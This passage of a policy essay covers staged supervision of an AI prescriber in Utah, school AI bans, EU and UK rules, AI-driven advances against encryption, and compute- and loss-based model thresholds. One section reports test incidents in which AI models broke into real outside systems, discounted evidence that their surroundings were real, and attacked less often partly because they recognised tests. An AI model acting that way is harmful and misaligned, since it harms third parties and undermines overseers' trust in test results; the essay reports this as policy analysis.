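Supervision loosens in stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it. The AI then prescribes directly, and a physician reviews each decision afterwards until the 500th patient. From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which quotes the company's description, differs slightly, with two physicians at the start and a 10% sample each month at the end. To advance, the company needs 95%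 agreement between the AI and physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Nolla already reports that clinicians agree with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations, so the agreement target is not demanding.

### What 500 patients can show

A clean record over a few hundred patients is weaker evidence than it looks. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take as the upper bound the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

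p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 100 cases without a serious error, the 95% upper confidence bound on the serious error rate is about 3%, and after 500 it is about 0.6%. That may be good enough for a mild skin condition.

But those bounds apply to patients as a whole. Suppose 2% of them belong to a group for whom the AI does badly, such as people whose skin tone was rare in the photographs it learned from. This group is hypothetical, but one would expect the AI to do worse on cases that were rare in its training data.

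| Patients treated with no serious error | Upper bound, all patients | Patients from the 2% group | Upper bound, that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 2 | 78% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 10 | 26% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 100 | 3.0% |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 300 | 1.0% |

If the AI made a serious error for one in ten members of the group and for nobody else, the pilot would still have about a one-in-three chance of reaching its 500th patient without a serious error. The agreement target is even less sensitive, because an AI that was wrong about all ten members of the group and right about everyone else would agree with physicians in 98% of cases and pass easily. Later sampling would be slow to catch the problem. The next 1,000 patients would include about 20 from the group, and a physician who checked a tenth of the prescriptions would see about two of them.

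Staged permission can therefore fail to expose the weak spots that matter most in an uneven system. The table is also based on the assumption that reviewers recognise every serious error, but they may overlook some when they read a plausible decision after the fact.

Before the pilot starts, the developer could run the AI on 100 stored cases from each group that it might handle badly. This would be faster than waiting for 5,000 patients to learn about 100 of them. Someone would have to guess which groups those are, but dermatologists' guesses would probably be better than relying on a random sample.

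The state has already made a change of this kind in another pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions that a physician has written. The company originally moved to lighter supervision after 250 prescriptions in total, according to Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, but now each group of medications needs 250 of its own. If ten groups had shared the original 250 equally, each would have had 25 cases and an upper bound of about 11%, compared with 1.2% for 250 cases. A drug that patients rarely need may never reach 250 during the pilot, in which case physicians will keep approving its renewals.

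The new rule separates drugs but not patients, so it could still miss a fault that affects one kind of patient across every drug. Doctronic's monthly reports could help reveal such a fault. *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) requires separate figures for how often physicians agree with the AI's approvals and with its refusals. The state could ask for the same figures by age or diagnosis.

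Some conditions depend on the AI's own judgment, just as a self-driving car must judge whether it is snowing. Legion Health's AI also renews prescriptions, and the Utah Department of Commerce requires it to transfer the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy. A physician reviewing approved renewals would discover a warning sign the AI missed only by reading the conversation.

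The short list of drugs protects Nolla's patients best. A wrong cream will usually irritate the skin until the patient stops using it, so a 26% bound for a small group is tolerable. The same bound would not be tolerable for flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that Utah has removed from Doctronic's list. When choosing pilots, the office is likewise less willing to test a use the more harm a wrong answer could do and the harder that harm would be to undo.

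### Review that counts

Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) summarises a draft law on clinical AI that the office published on 24 November. The draft defines "meaningful review" as a licensed provider evaluating the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient, with authority to change it. A review does not count if it covers only a sample of outputs, happens after the output reaches the patient, or is done by a clinician who has too many outputs or too little time to judge the one at hand.

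By this definition, Nolla's AI has meaningful review for its first 100 patients and none after that. The draft would allow such systems only under a sandbox agreement, which the office can extend at most twice, by 12 months each time. An AI that had prescribed acne cream safely for three years would then seem to need a physician's approval for every prescription again, unless the legislature made a permanent exception. Sandboxes are good for gathering evidence, but the state also needs a way for systems that do well to keep operating after the sandbox ends.

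The draft would also treat whoever controls an autonomous system as a health care provider, so patients could sue them for malpractice. Liability affects how clinicians use AI systems, even those the state has approved. Nonalgorithmic describes an experiment in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a bleed in the brain. With no AI involved, 56.3% sided with the patient. That share was 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed, but 48.8% when participants also learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. Clinicians who expect such verdicts have a reason to follow the AI even where it is weak. Publishing the AI's error rates for each use would protect clinicians who rightly overrule it.

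State permission may not be enough. Sara Gerke, a law professor, points out in an interview with ASCO AI in Oncology that a sandbox can waive state requirements but not federal ones. She asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs review by the Food and Drug Administration.

### Two school bans

In September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States announced bans on pupils' use of generative AI. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's is a moratorium for all pupils, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). Both rules depend on who is using AI, not on what they use it for.

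Research suggests that AI's effect on learning depends on how pupils use it. In November, Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* covered a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, only 52 of which could test cause and effect. Pupils generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently.

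The bans stop pupils from using AI for tutoring as well as for writing their essays. A rule that allowed only tutoring would fit the evidence better, but the same chatbot can do both, and teachers can't see how pupils use it at home. A district could approximate such a rule by approving tutoring software that gives hints but doesn't write essays, and by having pupils do their graded writing in class.

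The bans are still defensible as a temporary measure. There is so little evidence of a consistent benefit that a district probably loses little by waiting a year, and lifting a ban is easier than breaking a habit of using AI. The wait would be more useful if the district tried approved software in randomly chosen schools during that time.

### The EU's list and the UK's regulators

Utah gives permission to one company at a time. Apart from its rules for general-purpose models, the EU's AI Act applies the same duties to every supplier of AI for certain high-risk uses. It lists eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. AI that is a safety component in products the EU already regulates, such as lifts, can also count as high-risk. Before they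 sell a system, suppliers must assess its risks, document it, design it so that people can oversee it, and test its accuracy.

The high-risk list is more specific than its eight headings suggest. Software that ranks job applicants counts as high-risk, but a tool that only converts their CVs into a standard format may be exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task. In education, the list covers AI that marks pupils' work or decides who gets a place. A chatbot that writes a pupil's essay is not listed, although that was the main worry in New York and Los Angeles.

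None of these duties applies yet. The duties for the eight areas were due to start in August 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A major reason was that the technical standards suppliers need to comply were not ready. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, so the duties for the eight areas will start more than six and a half years after the proposal.

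In its 2023 white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the UK government asked existing regulators to apply five broad principles, including safety and fairness, in their own fields, rather than drawing up a list itself. The medicines regulator deals with diagnostic software, for example, and the financial regulator with AI in lending. For driving, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows vehicles to be authorised for particular places and circumstances, which writes the idea of an operational design domain into law.

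This approach suits uneven AI well where a regulator is strong, because its staff already know which errors are dangerous, but it leaves gaps elsewhere. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warned in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) that large parts of the economy, including recruitment, are not fully covered by any regulator. A rejected applicant in Britain might have to work out whether to complain about an AI's decision to the data protection regulator or the equality regulator. The EU's list at least makes clear that suppliers of hiring software have duties, although those duties don't start until late 2027.

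### Where bounded permission works

Permission for one bounded use works best where users already need an approval that they cannot easily avoid. Pharmacists won't dispense a prescription drug without a prescription, and a company cannot run a robotaxi service without a permit. Because the company has to apply, the regulator knows whom to call when something goes wrong. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) make a similar point in *Mapping AI Policy* about the roughly 150 AI laws that American states enacted in 2025. They argue that a law is likely to be more effective the more precisely lawmakers identify the harm and the party best placed to prevent it.

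The regulator also needs a way to measure success. For acne treatment, it can check how often the software's decisions match those of physicians, though this measure misses some things. Hiring has no comparable measure, because researchers have counted at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, and many of them conflict. The regulator would have to choose among them to write a permit for hiring software, and a company could comply with the permit while failing the definition that a rejected applicant cares about.

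Informal use escapes these rules because nobody applies for permission. Utah can stop Nolla's AI from treating severe acne, but a patient can describe the same acne to a general chatbot and follow its advice. Informal use also happens at work, where some employers seem not to know that their staff use AI. Under the EU's AI Act, a business that adapts a general chatbot to rank job applicants can take on a supplier's legal duties. A shop owner who pastes six CVs into a chatbot may well never find out that these duties exist.

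General agents cause a different difficulty because a single request can fall under several regulators. Someone with a rash might ask an agent to identify it, book an appointment, dispute the insurer's refusal to pay and tell an employer about the absence. Medical, insurance and employment law all apply, and the agent could comply with each while passing the patient's diagnosis to the employer. Xavier warns that use across many sectors makes it harder to evaluate general-purpose systems and to decide who is responsible for them. One remedy is a rule that an agent may pass medical details to an insurer or employer only with the patient's consent to that particular message.

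Lists also go out of date. Zachary Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that regulators risk getting stuck because "regulation tends to move slowly". A use missing from the EU's list has no high-risk duties until officials add it, which may be years after AI becomes good enough for people to rely on. Entries can also stay on the list after they are no longer needed. Xavier suggests reviewing AI rules every three or six months, and sorting uses by sector, type of risk and how easily someone can undo a mistake. A legislature could not keep to that schedule, but it could fix the sorting principles in law and let a regulator update the list.

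Permission under a Utah agreement lapses after a year unless the office renews it, whereas a permanent list stays the same until someone changes it. Automatic expiry suits uses in which mistakes are serious, because the company must produce new evidence to continue. It suits safeguards poorly, because a requirement for human review could lapse just because an office was too busy to renew it.

Permit systems don't restrain people who would never apply for a permit, such as a thief who wants an AI's help to break into a hospital's records. Protection against that use has to come from controls on the model or from the hospital's own defences.

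## What governments did when AI became very strong in one field

Encryption can keep a thief who breaks into a hospital's network from reading its records. The encryption that protects most internet traffic depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In the autumn of 2026 AI became extremely good at mathematics, and by early December American officials were urging the owners of the country's most sensitive networks to replace their encryption at once.

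### Which results threaten encryption

RSA, an encryption method from the 1970s, is safe only while nobody can find the two primes multiplied to make a very large number. The public record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. On 3 September Eric Lu of the software company Cognition reached 862 bits with the company's AI agent, Devin. On 19 September Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits with Claude, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips in idle machines.

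On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), so the model solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. That rate could be good enough for codebreaking, where one success is enough.

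On 26 October OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The hypothesis, which computer scientists had widely assumed to be true, is that the time needed to solve a problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. Anthropic posted its own refutation, an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in 2^o(n) steps, meaning that the exponent grows more slowly than n. Anthropic also used Claude to cut the Riemann proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 within a week of the proof's release in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #196*, 2026).

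Neither of these two results breaks encryption. Anyone can rewrite the search for a key as a 3-SAT formula, but the formula has far more variables than the key has bits. If the formula for a 128-bit key had 10,000 variables, an algorithm that took 2^(n/50) steps for n variables would need 2^200 steps, while trying every key takes only 2^128. The Riemann proof confirms what mathematicians had long assumed about the primes, but it doesn't provide a faster way to find the two primes used to make a particular key.

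The factoring records do matter, but mainly for old keys. The best public method for factoring a number N takes roughly

work ≈ exp[1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)]

which gives these estimates:

| Length of RSA key | Work compared with the 896-bit record |
|---|---|
| 1,024 bits | about 30 times |
| 2,048 bits | about 35 billion times |
| 3,072 bits | about 100 million billion times |

Weis said that many organisations with large fleets of data-centre chips could now break 1,024-bit keys. In early November Google DeepMind announced that its agents, guided by human experts, had found two more weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA. But American standards stopped allowing keys of that length for new digital signatures after 2013, and websites now typically use 2,048 bits. On this evidence alone, officials would only need to find equipment that still uses 1,024-bit keys, which its owners should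 have replaced a decade ago.

However, the table remains valid only as long as nobody finds a better method, and AI had just become good at finding them.

### What officials disclosed

On 2 December three American agencies published a joint statement on cryptography. They were the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president; the National Security Agency, which breaks foreign codes and protects secret networks; and CISA, which helps to protect civilian infrastructure. They wrote that American AI companies had "disclosed discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". After consulting the companies, they judged that these advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". They also noted that models able to solve famous open problems in mathematics have consequences for digital security.

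The agencies did not name the encryption concerned. Outsiders tried to identify it from technical guidance the NSA published at the same time, which told operators to look for several algorithms, including most elliptic curves. Elliptic-curve methods are newer than RSA and do the same job with shorter keys. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that the popular 256-bit curves are probably much weaker than cryptographers had thought, and that RSA might still serve as a stopgap. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because earlier NSA guidance had already specified the same larger curves and longer RSA keys. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, adds that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each kind, so an algorithm missing from its list isn't necessarily insecure.

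Hurst's objection is good, but Valsorda's conclusion has other support. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that one of these curves, P-256, was broken. Cryptographers may call a curve broken even when the attack is still too slow to use. The best known attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2^128 steps. If a new one took 2^100, they would call the curve broken, because the attack would be about 270 million times faster than it should be. Yet a computer doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to find one key. An alarmed cryptographer and a calm official could therefore both be right, at least until the attack improves.

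Many readers confused these discoveries with a result Anthropic had published two days earlier about lattices, the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. These are the main post-quantum standards, designed to resist the large quantum computers that may one day break both RSA and elliptic curves. Anthropic found no practical attack but became "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). The next day NIST (2026), the institute that sets American civilian standards, wrote that it remained confident in the new algorithms.

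On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption protecting the internet. They added that the findings did not affect the post-quantum standards (VandeHei 2026, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*). Such weaknesses may be hard to keep secret, since two companies reached the same kind of result separately and a third could too.

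### Who has to change their encryption, and when

The US government had been planning the move to post-quantum cryptography for years because of quantum computers. President Trump sped it up with an executive order in June 2026, and in October *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out NIST's approach. *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the dates in that report, and *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) lists the deadlines in the order. Otto says the order moved the whole federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, but the October report fits Matishak and Martin's account better.

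| Who | Plan before December | Request in December |
|---|---|---|
| Owners, operators and vendors of national security systems | Quantum-resistant algorithms in new purchases from 1 January 2027 | Speed up immediately, list the algorithms in use and remove unapproved ones |
| Federal agencies | Most important systems by 2030 for exchanging keys and by 2031 for digital signatures; everything by 2035 | Speed up "aggressively", starting with high-risk systems |
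| Federal contractors | New standards by the end of 2030 | No separate date |
| Other organisations | NIST approval for RSA and elliptic curves to end after 2035 | Change "as soon as possible" |

The last request came from the companies as well as the government. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle signed a joint statement supporting the faster move. Cloudflare and Google were already aiming for 2029. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre asked organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to hurry, but advised most users to take "a measured approach".

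None of the December requests came with a new deadline. The 1 January rule was already in place, and it covers only new purchases. Five weeks after publishing its timetable, NIST promised one with earlier dates.

One reason to hurry is that thieves can store encrypted data now and decrypt it later, and the NSA wrote that adversaries are already storing it. The cryptographer Michele Mosca's test for this adds the years the data must stay secret to the years the change will take. If the total is longer than the time until someone can break the old encryption, the change is already late. If a hospital needs to keep records private for ten years and finishes changing its encryption in 2035, the old method has to hold until 2045. Finishing in 2030 brings that forward to 2040, which is still a long time to rely on a method that may have weakened this year.

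Soghoian also worries about rushing. He fears that organisations will push through changes in a panic that they should have spent years testing, and that important systems will go down as a result. The agencies' silence about the algorithms makes this worse, because organisations that don't know which keys are weak can't replace those first. The agencies presumably wanted to avoid telling attackers where to look, which is sensible. But Valsorda published his guess on the day of the announcement, so the secrecy may have confused hospital administrators more than it hindered skilled attackers.

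The lattice result shows that some uncertainty about the new standards is also unavoidable. Hybrid encryption partly addresses this by combining an old method with a new one, so that an attacker has to break both. Ivezic (2026) reports in *NIST IR 8547 Final* that the October plan provides a way to certify hybrid key exchange.

### A pause in one kind of research

The public announcement followed months of private talks. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause this research, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it.

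Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all did so, according to two people familiar with the matter cited by Reuters (*NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, The Jerusalem Post). Anthropic had been holding back since October and Google since November. OpenAI's chief research officer told staff to stop using AI on problems whose solutions might break encryption, including factoring, according to a report in The Information that is partly reproduced in int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026). The pauses cover one field, unlike the general slowdown that some AI executives have proposed.

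The NSA is now considering longer-lasting rules. People in the AI industry might need a government security clearance for sensitive work on encryption, and the agency might get the first look at any significant finding. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The last comparable effort, the 1990s attempt to control the use and export of strong encryption, failed.

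A field-specific rule of this kind gives up far fewer of AI's benefits than restricting AI as a whole, and it targets an ability that could do harm everywhere at once. However, even if three companies agree to stop, nobody has shown that developers elsewhere will. The pause could also stop useful work, because the best way to find out whether the new standards are sound is to have strong AI attack them. Valsorda is reassured by the thought that the lattice result was the best attack the companies could find, but that is less reassuring if they have stopped looking.

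Anthropic shared the lattice result with the government and a group of outside cryptographers before publishing it, which suggests a narrower rule. Under that arrangement, companies could keep testing the new standards and pause only their attacks on encryption that organisations can't yet replace. An outside group should see findings at the same time as the NSA, because the NSA breaks codes and so has a reason to keep some weaknesses secret.

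### Attacks that already use AI

In June the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that new AI models were changing both cyberattacks and cyber defence, according to DW. *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August more than 100 companies wrote that organisations had only months to prepare.

On 24 November Britain's cyber agency described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted hacking since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, against fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double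 Trouble* (2026). That is about eight times the daily rate, though nobody knows how many of the breaches involved AI. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, as *Newsweek* reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

The British agency found that these attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This is encouraging, but the finding covers only the attacks the agency saw, and a really new technique would be harder to notice. Good practice also includes installing every update promptly, which many organisations have never managed.

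Rushed updates can also make systems fail. Between 11 and 17 November, separate failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, and a network fault led to the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had found no sign of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures. But organisations are racing to fix flaws that AI has found, and the director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's failure on such a fix. If a specialist agency can disable its own systems this way, so can a small hospital. It would be safer to update machines that face the internet within days, and to test changes before installing them on equipment that keeps patients alive.

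### How long a restricted release helps

Developers can also hold back a model so that defenders get it first. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding flaws in software, to a limited group of technology companies and organisations that maintain critical software, but did not release it to the public. The aim was for them to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

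That head start lasts only until someone publishes a similar model that anyone can download. Epoch AI estimated in October that downloadable models trail the best closed ones in this field by six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026). A gap that opened in April would therefore have closed in October or November. Attacks rose at about that time, but this may be a coincidence, since the British agency found nothing new in the methods.

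The gap was smaller for AI in general, at about three months in December according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). A government that used this figure would have undervalued a restriction on hacking ability by about half. Both gaps are estimates from test scores, and a downloadable model that matches an older model's score may still be worse at a real break-in.

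Even seven months is a short time to fix software. Suppose a company finds a flaw in the first month and issues an update in the third. A hospital that installs updates twice a year may not get it until the ninth month, two months after attackers could have found the same flaw with a free model. Restricted release mainly helps software firms, since their customers benefit only if they install the fixes in time. A government that relies on it should also pay for faster updates in public services.

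### Skilled at breaking in, poor at judging where

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during testing. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

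A company that hires a person to test its defences can assume that anyone skilled enough to get in will also check whose system it is, but it can't assume the same of these models.

Better information might not be enough to stop a model from attacking. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, replayed a separate incident from its own July tests, in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attack, according to *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). When asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may disappear in real use.

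A regulator shouldn't treat a model's answers about right and wrong as evidence of what it will do with hacking tools. Until models behave more dependably, protections outside the model are safer. A test network with no physical connection to the internet contains an attack even if the model badly misjudges its surroundings. Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations in October.

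### Warning time

The government seems to have learned of the encryption problem in the summer, and the public heard about it in December. But outsiders had some warning, because breaking encryption resembles the mathematics that AI had already mastered. Both are hard to do but easy to check, and AI has improved fastest on that kind of work. Anyone can check a pair of prime factors by multiplying them. After a jump in AI's mathematical ability, officials should ask which other safeguards rely on a problem that is hard to solve but easy to check. Finding software flaws is an obvious candidate, because it is easy to check whether a program crashes. This is only one case, and it is weak evidence about the order in which AI will master work that nobody can score.

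At the end of September, the NSA (2026) also announced measures to protect secret networks, giving the threat from quantum computing as the reason. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, argues that AI will gain abilities in ways nobody considered in advance, and that planning from a fixed list of what it can do starts from a bad premise. The United States was lucky in this case, because replacing the encryption that quantum computers threaten also replaces the encryption that AI has weakened.

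Planners can't count on that happening again, but they can make encryption methods easier to replace. Security engineers call this crypto-agility. An organisation keeps a record of where it uses encryption and builds its systems so that it can swap one method for another without an outage. Otto quotes Chris Hickman, of the security company Keyfactor, calling this the priority now. Keyfactor sells products for this, but Hurst gives the same advice, and it holds whichever guess about elliptic curves is correct.

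A software company can often fix a flaw in weeks, so a head start of six or seven months is useful. Replacing encryption across a government takes years, and even the 2030 deadline is much further off than any head start so far would cover. Attacking encryption may take more computing power than most developers can afford, which would lengthen the head start. But restricting AI companies can only shorten the period when encryption is at risk, and most of the protection has to come from replacing it.

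### Harm that crosses sectors

Regulating each use of AI separately does not help with either problem. A hospital that bans AI has the same weak cryptographic keys as one that uses it everywhere. The same few algorithms also protect bank logins, private calls, cars and electricity grids, so a weakness in one of them affects every regulator's sector, but no single regulator is responsible for it.

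Standards bodies are better placed to act, since one NIST decision about which algorithms remain acceptable affects suppliers in every industry. Sector regulators are still needed because they know which systems matter most and which cannot be shut down even briefly. A health regulator could require hospitals to protect long-lived records before appointment reminders, and an energy regulator could schedule grid changes for months when demand is low.

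The organisations with the most to lose may be the least able to move quickly. Hickman expects the greatest difficulty in critical infrastructure and wherever money and staff are short. A small water company, for example, may run its pumps on controllers that cannot accept a new algorithm. It needs someone to pay for new controllers, or at least to help it take the old ones off the internet.

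## Rules triggered by a measure of the whole model

Research at a few AI companies made the water company's encryption less safe, and a water regulator has no authority over those companies. A government that wants to act there needs a rule about the models themselves and a way to decide which of the many thousands of models the rule covers. With a whole-model trigger, one measurement determines whether a model is covered, and the developer's duties then apply whatever people use the model for.

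### The case for one number

Developers can take such a measurement early. Before a training run starts, they know roughly how much computing it will need. They can also measure pretraining loss before the second stage of training, in which the model learns to do tasks through reinforcement learning. But they cannot test whether a model can help someone make a weapon until the model is nearly finished, and by then staff may already be using it.

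A numerical threshold also leaves less to argue about. Lawyers can dispute for years whether a hiring tool performs only a narrow procedural task, but a training run either used more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) or it didn't. A run that large is hard to hide because somebody has to build or rent a large data centre and supply its electricity. At a realistic 4 × 10^14 operations a second, one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, would need about 7,900 years, and even 30,000 of them would need more than three months.

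A rule based on one overall measure can also cover uses that nobody thought to list. The EU's list of high-risk uses has no entry for finding mathematical weaknesses in encryption, and no sector regulator was likely to propose one. A rule about very capable models still covers that use, as long as models that score highly overall also tend to be strong in untested fields. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, though this is a weaker guide to specialised models.

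### Limits on training compute

Under the EU's AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must test the model, including with deliberate attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The limit mainly determines who has to make the case, because the developer can argue that a model above it poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can add a model below it based on its abilities or number of users.

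California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A developer must publish a transparency report with each new model above the threshold. If its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10^26 figure.

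*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* warned in February 2025 that laws of this kind assumed AI would become more capable through larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to models that reason at length before answering. Size is also an imperfect guide to capability. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5.

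The clearest evidence against these limits came from a developer. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) attributes this to better algorithms, which let a developer get more ability from the same amount of computing. Kaplan thinks a company could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run. The fullest account of his post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026, in Chinese), adds that many of the models used far less than that, according to his colleague Sam McCandlish.

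California's SB 53 requires a transparency report only for models above the limit, so Anthropic would have no duty to publish one for a Claude model below it, however capable the model was. The framework requirement applies to the company, so Anthropic must meet it if it has trained even one model above the limit. A rival that reached the same ability without ever training a model above the limit would have neither duty.

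Anthropic has argued since June for lowering the limit to 10^25 operations. That would help for a while. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that pace, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about 15 months, and legislators will have to cut the limit again. Each cut also extends the rules to more developers, because far more can afford the smaller run.

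Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since companies use it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A law could therefore base its threshold on a company's yearly spending on AI research instead of the compute used in one training run. This threshold would miss a small company that copied a leading company's methods, but companies would have a harder time staying below it by improving their algorithms.

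### How a limit on pretraining loss would work

*Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. On 22 November he proposed that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone.

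To measure loss, researchers take text that they kept out of the training data and record the probability p the model gives to each correct next token (a word or part of one). For N tokens,

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

and perplexity is e^loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options each time.

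OpenAI measured its models on code from its own codebase. GPT-4o has a loss of 0.904, GPT-6.2 Astra 0.761 and an unreleased November model 0.732. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token (the geometric mean) rose from about 40% to 47% and then 48%. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year since February.

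This measure fixes the main fault of compute limits, because a better algorithm lowers the loss even when the number of operations stays the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, agrees that it is a good candidate for such a metric, but he warns that laboratories use different data and ways of splitting text into tokens, so their scores are hard to compare. Anthropic's figures are on a different scale, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 0.237. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project think this problem can be solved. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) write in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a third party could test every company on one shared dataset.

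Deciding where to set the limit is harder. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Officials could agree on 0.73 without knowing whether it falls just before or just after the point where a model becomes dangerous in biology. Pachocki himself lists this gap between loss and practical tests among the proposal's weaknesses.

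### Three objections from Anthropic

Kaplan finds loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be, but he objects to using it as a limit because it doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. His evidence compares loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined index of benchmark scores that METR also used.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Combined index |
|---|---|---|
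| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
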